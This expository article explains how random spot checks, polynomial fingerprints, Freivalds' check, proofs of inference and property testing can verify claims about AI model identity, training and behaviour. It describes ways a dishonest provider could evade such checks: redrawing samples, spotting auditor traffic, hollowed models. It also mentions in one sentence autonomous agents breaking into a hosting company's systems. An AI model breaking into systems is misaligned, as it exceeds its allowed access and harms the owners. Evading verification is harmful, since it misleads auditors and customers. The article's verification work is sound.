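# How far random spot checks can verify claims about trained models

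## What a random spot check can show

Companies that train AI models or serve them to users publish claims about those models that outsiders mostly have to take on trust. In a spot check, the party testing a claim (the verifier) examines a few items chosen at random and draws a conclusion about the rest, as accountants do with ledgers and election officials do with paper ballots. The party making the claim is called the prover. For an AI model, the items might be answers to requests, entries in a log of computations, steps of the training run, or individual weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training.

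A provider makes a claim about identity when it states that its API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests, serves one particular published set of weights. A developer makes a claim about history when it states that it trained a model only on a declared dataset, and a claim about behaviour when it states that the model breaks some rule, such as a ban on revealing personal addresses, less than once in a thousand requests. One answer that the declared weights could not have produced refutes the identity claim, and one training step on undeclared data refutes the history claim. One revealed address does not refute the behaviour claim, because that claim allows for a few violations. The behaviour claim also has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which requests count and how often each kind occurs.

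Outsiders can check few of the claims that developers publish. In *From Claim to Check*, an audit from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Chaudhury assessed whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. On a six-field rubric, 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable. The most common failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and missing access to the developer's evaluation setting. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from model cards and benchmark reports and found 38.1% well supported, compared with 26.3% of safety claims. Neither audit measured whether the claims were true. Sampling does not help with ambiguous wording, because a verifier has to know what would count as a bad item. It can help when a claim is precise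 but outsiders cannot examine everything.

### What the verifier gets to see

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software uses these probabilities to pick the next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, along with the text. During training, the model's weights change in many small steps, and developers save copies of them, called checkpoints, along the way.

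A verifier may have the model's weights, its outputs, or records of the computation. If it has the weights, it can compare their values directly. If it has only outputs, it sees text and perhaps log-probabilities, and the prover controls what it receives. If it has records, such as request logs, or checkpoints and the order of the training data, it can rerun a logged piece of the computation and check whether the result matches.

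How much an auditor gains from more access depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied the number of queries, the auditor's computing capacity, and the level of access, which ranged from outputs alone through log-probabilities to the model's internal activations. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. But access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. That second task is closer to the situation here, where the prover may be lying, although the experiment used small classifiers rather than large language models.

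Auditors often get little access. Goyal and colleagues recount that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

### The detection bound

Suppose the claim is false for a fraction ε of the items. A randomly chosen item is then good with probability 1 − ε, and n independent choices are all good with probability (1 − ε)^n. That is the chance that the verifier finds nothing wrong. To keep it at or below some miss rate δ, the verifier needs

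n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε,

where the approximation holds for small ε. For a miss rate of 5%, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the rule of thumb is three divided by the fraction one wants to catch.

| Deviating fraction ε | Checks for a 5% miss rate | Checks for a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| one in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

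The number of random checks needed grows slowly with the desired confidence, but quickly as the fraction that deviates gets smaller. Cutting the miss rate from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more checks, while catching a deviation one tenth the size takes ten times as many.

The formula does not include the size of the collection, so the same 299 checks catch a 1% deviation in ten thousand log entries or in ten billion. (If the verifier never draws the same item twice, a small collection needs slightly fewer checks, such as 294 for ten thousand entries.) Before language models existed, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues used this result in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to check that a storage company still held a customer's file. If the company has corrupted 1% of 10,000 blocks, checking about 460 random blocks will detect this with probability above 99%. *Trusting What You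 Cannot See* (2026) applies the calculation to the computations behind fine-tuning and serving a model. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are compromised, checking 10 finds a problem about 65% of the time. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, apply the calculation to segments of a training run.

The size of the collection does matter if the cheating involves a fixed number of items rather than a fixed share. One altered entry is 1% of a hundred entries but only a millionth of a million, so the required sample grows with the collection. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) calculate that a verifier who opens 1,000 of 10,000 items has a 0.995 probability of finding at least one bad item if there are 50, but only a 0.10 probability if there is one.

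For the behaviour claim, a spot check that finds no violations gives an upper bound on how often the model breaks the rule. If the model breaks it in at least one request in a thousand, a random sample of 2,995 requests will contain at least one violation with a probability of at least 95%. A sample of that size with no violations is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. If the sample contains a few violations, the verifier needs a confidence interval for the rate instead.

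### What the bound rests on

The calculation assumes that the prover fixed the items before the verifier chose which ones to check, that the prover could not predict the choice, and that the verifier can judge each chosen item correctly. A dishonest prover will try to break the weakest of these assumptions.

A prover who learns which log entries the verifier will open can repair those and leave the rest. The standard defence is a commitment, in which the prover gives the verifier a cryptographic hash of each record before the draw. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, and finding a second file with the same value is infeasible. Any record opened later has to match its hash. The hashes reveal nothing about the records' contents, provided the prover mixes a secret random string into each record before hashing it.

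Karamuk and colleagues draw the sample using a public randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes a new random value every three seconds. The prover registers its hashes with several independent servers, and the value the beacon publishes two rounds later determines the sample. Neither side can influence the selection, and third parties can recompute it afterwards. If the prover does not produce a selected item, that item counts as failed, because otherwise the prover could withhold the bad ones.

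The prover can still cheat by registering several commitments to the same data, waiting for the draws, and publishing only the commitment with the luckiest draw. With ten bad items among 1,000 and a sample of 100, a single draw misses all ten with probability 0.35. If the prover secretly makes five attempts, the probability that at least one misses all ten is 0.88. Karamuk and colleagues propose allowing only one commitment, under a name agreed beforehand, and having the verifier query the servers directly for the commitment they hold under that name.

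A commitment covers only what the prover included in it. Even an honestly drawn sample of a log provides no evidence about requests that were never logged, so verifying that the log is complete requires a separate procedure.

A provider cannot commit in advance to a live API's answers, because they do not exist until someone requests them. A spot check is then unpredictable only if the provider cannot tell the verifier's requests from ordinary traffic. A provider that can tell them apart could answer the verifier with the right model and everyone else with a cheaper one, and the verifier would not detect this however many queries it sent.

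Judging an item correctly can be the hardest part. If the verifier recognises only half of the bad items it looks at, the effective ε halves and the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 598. Sometimes the verifier has no right answer to compare with. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked at 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models, which are models whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits so that they run on smaller machines. None contained enough information about how the publisher had produced the file for an outsider to regenerate it bit for bit. A mismatch could therefore result from tampering or only from a different compiler setting.

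### False alarms, misses and "far"

A verifier can make two errors: rejecting a true claim (a false alarm, with probability α) or accepting a false one (a miss, with probability δ). The table above assumes that good items always pass, so α is zero and a single failure proves the claim false. Real checks rarely meet that assumption. Suppose a good item fails one time in a thousand because of a harmless numerical difference. A verifier who makes 299 checks and rejects at the first failure will then wrongly accuse about 26% of honest provers.

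If honest items sometimes fail, the verifier can tolerate some failures and count them, but this takes more samples. Suppose 1% of honest items fail and the verifier wants to detect a further 1% of bad ones, with the rates of false alarms and missed detections both at 5%. It then needs roughly 1,600 checks, instead of the 299 it would need if honest items never failed. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper on checking AI agreements between rival states, points out that a mismatched hash could come from evasion, a cosmic ray flipping a bit, or a flaw in the checking software. A prover who knows this can pass off real cheating as a malfunction. Cankaya proposes measuring the typical false positives in advance and agreeing on a procedure of escalating disclosure that ends by definitively identifying the cause.

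Even if a spot check never raises false alarms, passing it does not establish that the claim is true of every item. Property testing, the branch of computer science that studies decisions made from a small part of a large object, defines precisely what passing does establish. Goldreich's *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing* calls an object ε-far from having a property if it differs from every object that has the property in more than a fraction ε of its entries. With probability at least 2/3 in each case, a tester must accept an object that has the property and reject one that is ε-far from having it. (Repeating the test and taking the majority verdict makes both error probabilities as small as desired.) The definition requires nothing for objects that lack the property but are not ε-far from having it, such as a copy of a model with one altered weight in a billion.

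Only the declared object satisfies an identity claim, so being far means that the deviating fraction exceeds ε. The detection bound applies only where the verifier can tell whether each item is bad by checking it alone, which is not possible for a property such as being sorted. In the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, half the entries would have to change to put it in order, but no entry is bad on its own, and a small random sample from a long list of this kind will almost always look sorted.

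### Cheating that depends on the odds

A 5% miss rate may be acceptable in an audit, because the people under audit usually care about being caught. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, gave this idea its standard form in cryptography. Earlier work had mostly assumed either parties who follow the rules while trying to learn more than they should, or parties who will do anything. A covert adversary may also do anything, but does not want the others to find out. Aumann and Lindell thought this described many companies, governments and individuals, who cannot risk the embarrassment of being caught.

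Their guarantee allows that cheating may succeed, but any attempt has at least a stated probability of being detected, which they call the deterrence factor. Their main protocol is a kind of spot check in which one party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation and opens all but one for inspection. With three copies, and a second parameter also set to three, the deterrence factor is 1/2. With both set to ten, it is about 9/10.

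The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how much the prover stands to gain and lose. If a prover gains G by cheating undetected and loses R if caught, and cares only about the expected payoff, it does at least as well by staying honest once the detection probability reaches G/(G + R). Karamuk and colleagues work out that a 10% chance of detection deters only if the penalty is at least nine times the gain. At 95%, a penalty of one nineteenth of the gain would be enough. If the prover secretly makes five draws, the 10% chance falls to one in a hundred thousand, and the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain. Repeated audits raise the chance of detection, from 10% for one audit to 72% over twelve independent audits, as long as the cheating continues through all of them.

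Sampling works best against this adversary when the profit from cheating grows with ε. A storage company that deletes customers' data to resell the space gains almost nothing by deleting a ten-thousandth of it, and a few dozen queries will expose it if it deletes a tenth. A provider that swaps in a cheaper model saves money in proportion to the requests it diverts. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for policing large training runs by inspecting randomly chosen chips, relied on the same relation, since an inspector is more likely to pick a chip used in a forbidden run if the run occupies more of the world's chips. The argument fails when the gain does not depend on ε. Ateniese and colleagues note that changing a single bit can destroy an encrypted file, and checking 460 random blocks is unlikely to catch a storage company hiding damage that small.

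## Checking that two sets of weights are identical

A random sample of a model's weights misses small changes for the same reason. Suppose that 1,000 of a model's 70 billion weights differ from the published ones. That is one in 70 million, so a verifier who reads a million random weights has only about a 1.4% chance of finding an altered one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 210 million reads, or 95% of the file if only one weight differed. Another kind of random check almost certainly catches even one altered weight. Each party has to read its own copy of the file in full, but the two need to exchange only a few bytes.

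### Polynomial fingerprints

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, often 16 of them, and the same bits also spell a whole number from 0 to 65,535. Call the numbers in the prover's file a₀, a₁, …, a_d, where d is one less than the number of weights, and treat them as the coefficients of a polynomial:

A(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a_d x^d (mod p).

Here p is a large prime, and "mod p" means keeping the remainder after division by p. The verifier builds a polynomial B(x) from its trusted copy in the same way. Once the prover can no longer change its file, the verifier picks a random whole number r between 0 and p − 1 and reveals it. The prover replies with A(r), and the verifier compares this with B(r). A(r) is a hash fingerprint, a short random digest for testing whether two files are identical.

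If the files are identical, the two values always agree, so there are no false alarms. If the files differ, then D(x) = A(x) − B(x) is a polynomial of degree at most d with at least one nonzero coefficient, and the verifier accepts the wrong file only if D(r) = 0. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots modulo a prime. If s is a root, then (x − s) can be factored out, leaving a polynomial one degree lower. A product is zero modulo a prime only if one of its factors is, so every other root must be a root of the remaining polynomial. So D(r) = 0 for at most d of the p possible choices of r, and the miss rate is at most d/p.

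For example, with p = 101, the files (3, 1, 4) and (5, 1, 2) give the polynomials 3 + x + 4x² and 5 + x + 2x². At r = 2 their values are 21 and 15, so the verifier detects the difference. The values agree only at r = 1, where both are 8, and at r = 100, where both are 6. The verifier would therefore miss the difference at 2 of the 101 possible points, and this fraction equals the bound, which is the degree divided by p.

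For 70 billion weights and p = 2^127 − 1, a prime with 39 digits, the miss rate is at most 7 × 10^10 divided by 1.7 × 10^38, or about 4 in 10^28. Each file is 140 gigabytes, while r and A(r) are 16 bytes each.

This is still a spot check, but of an encoded version of the file, a table of A(x) at all p points. Changing one weight changes almost every entry in the table, so ε is nearly 1 and a single random read is enough. Nobody has to write out the table, because either party can compute any entry from its own file.

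The bound fails if the prover learns r early. Nine 16-bit weights can take 2^144 combinations of values, but there are fewer than 2^127 possible fingerprints, so on average more than 100,000 combinations share each one. A prover who knows r can use standard algorithms to find another combination with the same fingerprint and substitute it for the original nine weights. The verifier therefore needs a new random point r for each comparison.

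### Cryptographic hashes

Anyone can compute a file's 256-bit digest with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, without needing a random point. Some files must share a digest, since there are more files than digests, but finding two by trial would take around 2^128 attempts. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists, whereas the bound d/p is proven and holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

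A hash is the right choice when a developer publishes a digest once and strangers later check their downloads against it, or when a prover must commit to a file before the verifier asks about it. A polynomial fingerprint cannot do either job, because anyone who knows the evaluation point can forge a match. It suits two parties who already hold fixed copies and can exchange a message. It also preserves arithmetic (the fingerprint of the sum of two files is the sum of their fingerprints), and the proof systems described below depend on this.

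A prover can use a Merkle tree of hashes to reveal parts of a committed file. It hashes each block of the file, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. To show that a block belongs to the file, the prover supplies the block and one neighbouring hash per level of the tree, or about 30 hashes for a billion blocks. Developers can use the same method to fix the order of their training data in advance.

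### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Comparing files says nothing about whether somebody computed correctly with them. Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, and in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a claimed product. Suppose a prover states that WX = Y, where W might hold weights, X the inputs to a layer and Y the outputs. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

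1. Choose a vector v whose entries are 0 or 1 at random.
2. Multiply X by v, and then multiply W by the result.
3. Multiply Y by v.
4. Accept if the two answers are equal.

Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let X have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The true product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). If the prover claims (4, 10) and (10, 21), the four possible vectors give these results:

| v | W(Xv) | Yv | Verdict |
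|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | reject |

One round misses a false claim with probability at most one half. If the claim is false, the matrix E = WX − Y has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Row i of Ev is that entry times v_j, plus terms that do not involve v_j. For any choice of the other entries of v, at most one of the two possible values of v_j makes this sum zero. Twenty independent rounds bring the miss rate below one in a million. If the verifier instead draws the entries of v from 0 to p − 1 and calculates modulo p, one round misses with probability at most 1/p.

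For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying them the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while a round of Freivalds' check takes about 50 million. Recomputing 1,000 random entries of Y would have only a 0.006% chance of finding a single wrong entry.

The check needs exact arithmetic, but graphics processors (GPUs) normally run language models with floating-point numbers, rounding the result of each operation. W(Xv) and Yv can therefore differ slightly even if the prover is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) shows that random projections are still useful for comparing a model's internal activations, given a suitable tolerance.

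### Spreading an error over a whole computation

A model's answer depends on many matrix products and other operations, and the verifier would need to see the matrices in every product to use Freivalds' check. Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this by encoding the whole computation, much as the polynomial encodes a file.

Take a simple computation in which the prover starts from a number t₀ and squares it n times modulo p, giving t₁, t₂, …, t_n. If it cheats at one step and does the rest correctly, the final result is usually wrong, yet a random sample of the steps will probably miss the bad one. So let the prover find the polynomial T(x) of degree at most n that passes through all the values, with T(0) = t₀, T(1) = t₁ and so on. Every step is correct exactly when T(x + 1) − T(x)² is zero at x = 0, 1, …, n − 1. A polynomial is zero at all those points only if it is a multiple of Z(x)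 = x(x − 1)…(x − n + 1). An honest prover can therefore produce a polynomial Q(x) such that

T(x + 1) − T(x)² = Q(x) · Z(x).

If even one step is wrong, no such Q exists. For any Q of degree at most n that the prover offers, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials of degree at most 2n, so they agree at no more than 2n points. The verifier picks a random r, asks for T(r), T(r + 1) and Q(r), calculates Z(r) itself, and checks the equation. It also confirms that T(0) and T(n) are the stated input and output. For a million steps and p = 2^127 − 1, a computation with a false step passes the equation check with a probability of about 1 in 10^32.

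This argument assumes that the prover chose T and Q before it saw r, and that both are polynomials of low degree. A commitment enforces the first assumption. To test the second, the verifier makes more random reads and rejects any table of values that is far from every low-degree polynomial.

The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, extends the idea to every claim with a proof that a computer can check efficiently. Each such claim also has a proof in a format that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and rejects any supposed proof of a false one with probability at least one half. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) invokes the theorem in a proposal for proving entire training runs.

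Practical systems cannot commit to a table with 10^38 entries, so they use a Merkle tree to commit to an encoding a few times longer than the data. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a prover with one version that makes the encoding eight times as long as the data. Each random read then has at most a 9/16 chance of missing an invalid encoding, and 128 reads reduce that chance to about 1 in 10^32. Song still has to assume part of the security argument for this version. These figures come from the detection bound with ε = 7/16, which stays the same however few errors the original computation contained.

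### Proofs of inference and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the statement is that the committed weights produced a certain answer to a certain prompt. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The customer needs neither the weights nor a GPU to check the proof. If the developer also proves its published test results against the same commitment, the customer knows that the same model produced both the test results and the answer.

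Proofs of this kind were very slow until recently. Song reports the 2024 figures in the table. The 2026 figures come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a new prover and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | 3,652 s for one inference on 128 virtual CPUs | yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 s for one inference on one GPU | yes |
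| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens on one GPU, in batches of 24 | yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | no |

zkLLM needed another 986 seconds to commit to the weights, according to Karvonen and colleagues, who also cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

The 2026 provers still need much more computation than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the same computation in Solberg's own serving software, and about 90 times as long as in a standard 8-bit server. At public GPU prices, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. An auditor can afford that for selected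 requests, but a provider that proved every answer would need many times its present computing capacity. Song therefore suggests committing to all responses and proving a random 1% of them. At an overhead of about 100 times, this roughly doubles the total computation.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the most probable continuation of the text before it, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and the rule for stopping. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Sable is therefore meant for models with published weights, where anyone can recompute the Merkle root. Its proofs are also large, at 135 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to verify on one processor core.

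Both systems replace the floating-point model with a whole-number version and prove that version's computation. Floating-point results depend on the order of operations, which changes with the server's load and hardware. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through the same software with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different outputs. The whole-number version is exactly repeatable but somewhat less accurate. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg's version picks the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, it scores up to 1.7 percentage points lower than the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A provider that uses such proofs has to serve the whole-number version to its customers, because the proof does not cover the original.

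Song leaves the floating-point model in place and proves that randomly chosen blocks of its computation are correct to within rounding error. Each proof covers only its own block, so the dependence on ε returns. With the default threshold of one half and 315 samples, a provider can skip almost half of the computation on every response and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and 6.6 times as much proving work. The default number of samples is so high partly because the prover derives the sample from its own commitment and can therefore redraw it. Song allows for 2^64 attempts. If an outside party supplies the random seed after the prover has committed, 153 samples are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

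Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, sample far less. They commit to the values at every block boundary of a 70-billion-parameter model and prove 5 of its 163 blocks. By Song's account, this takes 1,259 seconds, and only three of the five blocks are chosen at random from the interior, so one falsified interior block would go undetected about 98% of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) does not use the encoding. The prover commits to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and opens a few of them, along with the weights that connect them, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The guarantee is weaker, because a small deviation is visible only if the opened values include it.

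Even a complete proof does not establish that the committed model performs well. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model but fills much of it with zeros or other trivial weights, so that it takes little compute to run. The proof is still valid because the answers come from the committed weights. Customers who cannot see the weights need other evidence, such as proved test results, that the committed model is the one they were promised.

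### Same bits, same function, same server

Comparing bits is too strict a test if the claim is that two models compute the same function. In a layer of a neural network, each hidden unit combines the layer's inputs using its incoming weights and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. If somebody swaps two units together with all their weights, the layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. The function is unchanged, apart from possible rounding differences, but the file and its digest change. A layer of 10,000 units has so many possible orders that the count runs to more than 35,000 digits. A mismatched digest therefore proves that the files differ and leaves open whether the models do. (The order of the units can even help to show that one model descends from another.)

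Sorting the units into a standard order before hashing removes this ambiguity but not others. For example, if a unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the network's function unchanged.

Identical weights do not guarantee identical service. Karvonen and colleagues report that a bug in Anthropic's serving software systematically kept the most probable tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. Checking the weight files would not have revealed the bug, and it would not reveal a change to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the provider places before the user's text.

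A matching digest also doesn't show that a server is running the file. A provider can keep the published weights on a disk, compute any hash or polynomial fingerprint from them on request, and answer customers with a smaller model. Proofs of inference close this gap with the overhead described above, and hardware attestation does so with less. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that certain processors sign a certificate identifying the code they are running, which an auditor can check against the digest of a build of the public source code. The auditor still has to confirm that this code loads the published weights. According to Song, attestation reduces the throughput of an Nvidia H100 by 2.9% when it handles 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handles one, and the verifier has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware.

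## Testing a network by reading a sample of its weights

Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but a claim may be about the function a network computes, and many different files can encode the same function. Checking weights one at a time does not help test such a claim, because almost any value of a single weight is compatible with almost any function. Property testing can tell us more because it reads several weights together and checks whether they satisfy a relation that the property requires.

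### The linearity test

The oldest example is a test of whether a function f, which takes a string of k bits and returns one bit, is linear. This means that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y, where strings add position by position and 1 + 1 = 0. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994) proposed the test, now called the Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test, in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. It chooses x and y at random, reads f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and rejects f if the equation fails.

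A linear function always passes. The AND of two bits, which is 1 only for the string 11, is not linear. It differs from the nearest linear functions on one of the four inputs, so its distance from linear is 1/4. Of the 16 possible pairs (x, y), 6 violate the equation.

In *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved that a function at distance ε from the nearest linear function fails a round with probability at least ε, so the detection bound applies to rounds. To keep the miss rate at 5% for a function that is 1% away from linear, the verifier needs 299 rounds, or 897 reads, even if k = 100 and the full table of values has 10^30 entries.

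The proof is short. For each linear function g, let c_g be the share of inputs on which f and g agree, minus the share on which they disagree. Fourier analysis supplies two facts: the squares of all the c_g add up to 1, and

probability of passing = ½ + ½ · (sum of all c_g³).

The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c_g times the sum of the squares, which equals the largest c_g because the squares sum to 1. If the nearest linear function differs from f on a fraction ε of inputs, the largest c_g is 1 − 2ε, so f passes with probability at most 1 − ε.

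A less algebraic explanation uses f(x + r) + f(r), for a random string r, to estimate the value at x. If f is within ε of a linear function g, each of the two values read differs from g with probability at most ε, so the estimate equals g(x) with probability at least 1 − 2ε. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes this self-correction as the key idea behind the test. Conversely, if the equation holds for nearly all pairs, the estimates for each x nearly all agree, and the majority values form a linear function that matches f almost everywhere.

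When a function's values are not single bits, the share of tests it fails can be smaller than the share of inputs on which it differs from the nearest linear function. Bellare and colleagues give Coppersmith's example, a function on whole numbers modulo a multiple of 3 that rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 3. It differs from every linear function on at least two thirds of inputs but fails only two ninths of the tests.

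Choosing related entries also reveals that the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on is unsorted, even though a small random sample of it almost always looks sorted. *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* (Ron, 2025) describes a tester that picks a random position, reads the value there, and runs a binary search for that value, halving the list at each step as if it were sorted. If more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change to sort the list, the search ends in the wrong place for at least a fraction ε of starting positions, and for this list it does so for half of them.

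### Measuring how far a network is from a function

The weights of a trained network obey no such equation, so it is less obvious what a small sample of them could reveal. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) studies this question for very simple networks. The basic network has N inputs, each 0 or 1, and m hidden units. Each hidden unit adds up its weights from the inputs that are 1, then passes on the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise (ReLU). The output node takes a weighted sum of these values, and the network outputs 1 if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. All weights lie between −1 and 1, and the verifier can read any of them.

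The main property studied is that the network outputs 0 on every input. It matters because two networks compute the same function exactly when a third network, built from the differences between them, always outputs 0.

Czumaj and Sohler call a network close to the property if changing at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer can produce a network that gives the wrong answer on at most a fraction η of the 2^N possible inputs, and far otherwise. They saw little hope of obtaining results without η, because the relation between a network's weights and the function it computes is so complicated.

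Deciding the property exactly is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it for every network in time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP. The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the numbers add up to an even total W. Czumaj and Sohler build a network with one input for each number, one extra input, and three hidden units. When the extra input is 1, and the numbers whose inputs are 1 add up to S, the total at the output is

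1/W − |S/W − 1/2|.

This is positive only if S is exactly half of W. When the extra input is 0, the total is never positive. So the network outputs 1 for some input exactly when an equal split exists, and a method that could always determine whether such a network computes the constant 0 could solve the splitting problem. Without the ReLU, the question would be easy, because the verifier could multiply the two layers together and look for a positive entry.

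### A tester for the constant 0

The tester builds a miniature of the network:

1. Choose s inputs and t hidden units at random.
2. Read the weights between them, and the t weights from the chosen hidden units to the output.
3. Scale the miniature's total up by Nm/(st), so that it estimates the total in the full network, and subtract a margin of εNm/16.
4. Try every setting of the s chosen inputs, with all other inputs at 0. Reject if any setting gives a positive result, and otherwise accept.

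A network that is far from the constant 0 must have some input with a total above εNm/8. If no input had one, we could take a fraction ε of the hidden units, all with positive weights to the output, and change those weights to −1 and all the units' incoming weights to 1. (If there are too few such units, setting their output weights to 0 is enough.) Each changed unit would then subtract the number of ones in the input from the total. Almost every input has more than N/4 ones, so the changes would bring its total down to 0 or below. The network would therefore be close to the constant 0, which contradicts the assumption that it is far.

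A big enough sample estimates the large total for that one input to within εNm/16, so the estimate stays above the margin and the tester rejects.

If the network always answers 0, every setting in step 4 corresponds to an actual input on which the full network's total is at most 0. The sample size t has to be large enough for the estimates to be accurate for all 2^s settings at once. The margin is then larger than the sampling error, so the tester accepts.

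The number of reads grows roughly as 1/ε⁶ and does not depend on N or m. A similar tester works for the function that outputs 1 on every input except all zeros. Czumaj and Sohler extend both testers to several outputs and a fixed number of hidden layers.

These results are a long way from practical use. With ε = 10% and error rates of 5%, the published sample sizes require about 3 × 10^22 reads, far more than the number of weights in any existing model. Czumaj and Sohler did not try to optimise the constants, but even the smallest samples for which their proof works require about 10^18 reads, and step 4 would then go through 2^s settings with s in the millions. The number of reads also grows with depth, as 1/ε^(8ℓ) for ℓ hidden layers, so for ten layers and ε = 10% that factor alone is 10^80.

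### When a few reads are not enough

A verifier can also run the network on random inputs, which Czumaj and Sohler call the vanilla approach. They construct a network for which this fails. Its input bits form two groups, the second twice as large as the first. Each bit set to 1 in the first group raises the total, and each bit set to 1 in the second lowers it by twice as much. The network therefore outputs 1 only if the first group contains more than twice as many ones as the second. With 10,000 bits in the first group and 20,000 in the second, this happens for fewer than one random input in 10^542. The expected number of runs before the verifier sees a 1 grows exponentially with N. The weight tester detects such a network with a number of reads that does not grow with N, because step 4 includes settings in which the first group is on and the second is off.

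This advantage exists only when η is very small. By definition, a far network gives wrong outputs on more than a fraction η of inputs even before any changes. If η is 1%, running the network on 299 random inputs will reveal an error with 95% probability, without reading any weights.

The definition counts all inputs equally, although real inputs to a model don't resemble random bit strings. In the distribution-free version of the problem, an unknown distribution determines how much each input counts, and the verifier can draw inputs from it and read them one bit at a time. Czumaj and Sohler prove that the number of reads the verifier needs then grows at least as fast as N^(1−1/k) for every constant k.

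The argument for k = 2 compares two kinds of network. In both, half of the hidden units push the output up and half push it down. In the first kind, each weight into the upward units is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, while the weights into the downward units lean towards +1, so the network almost certainly answers 0 on every input. In the second kind, the inputs are secretly paired, and both inputs in a pair have the same random weight into each upward unit. If exactly one pair is on, an upward unit receives +2 or −2 with equal probability. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the average is 1, compared with 1/2 for two independent weights. This increase is enough to make the network answer 1. The input distribution contains only inputs with exactly one pair on, and making the network answer 0 on all of them would require changing a constant fraction of its weights.

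The weights look like random bits to a verifier until it has read both members of a pair, which takes about √N reads, as in the birthday problem. Drawing inputs from the distribution does not help much, because each input has only two ones among its N bits. Replacing the pairs with larger secret groups gives the bound for larger k.

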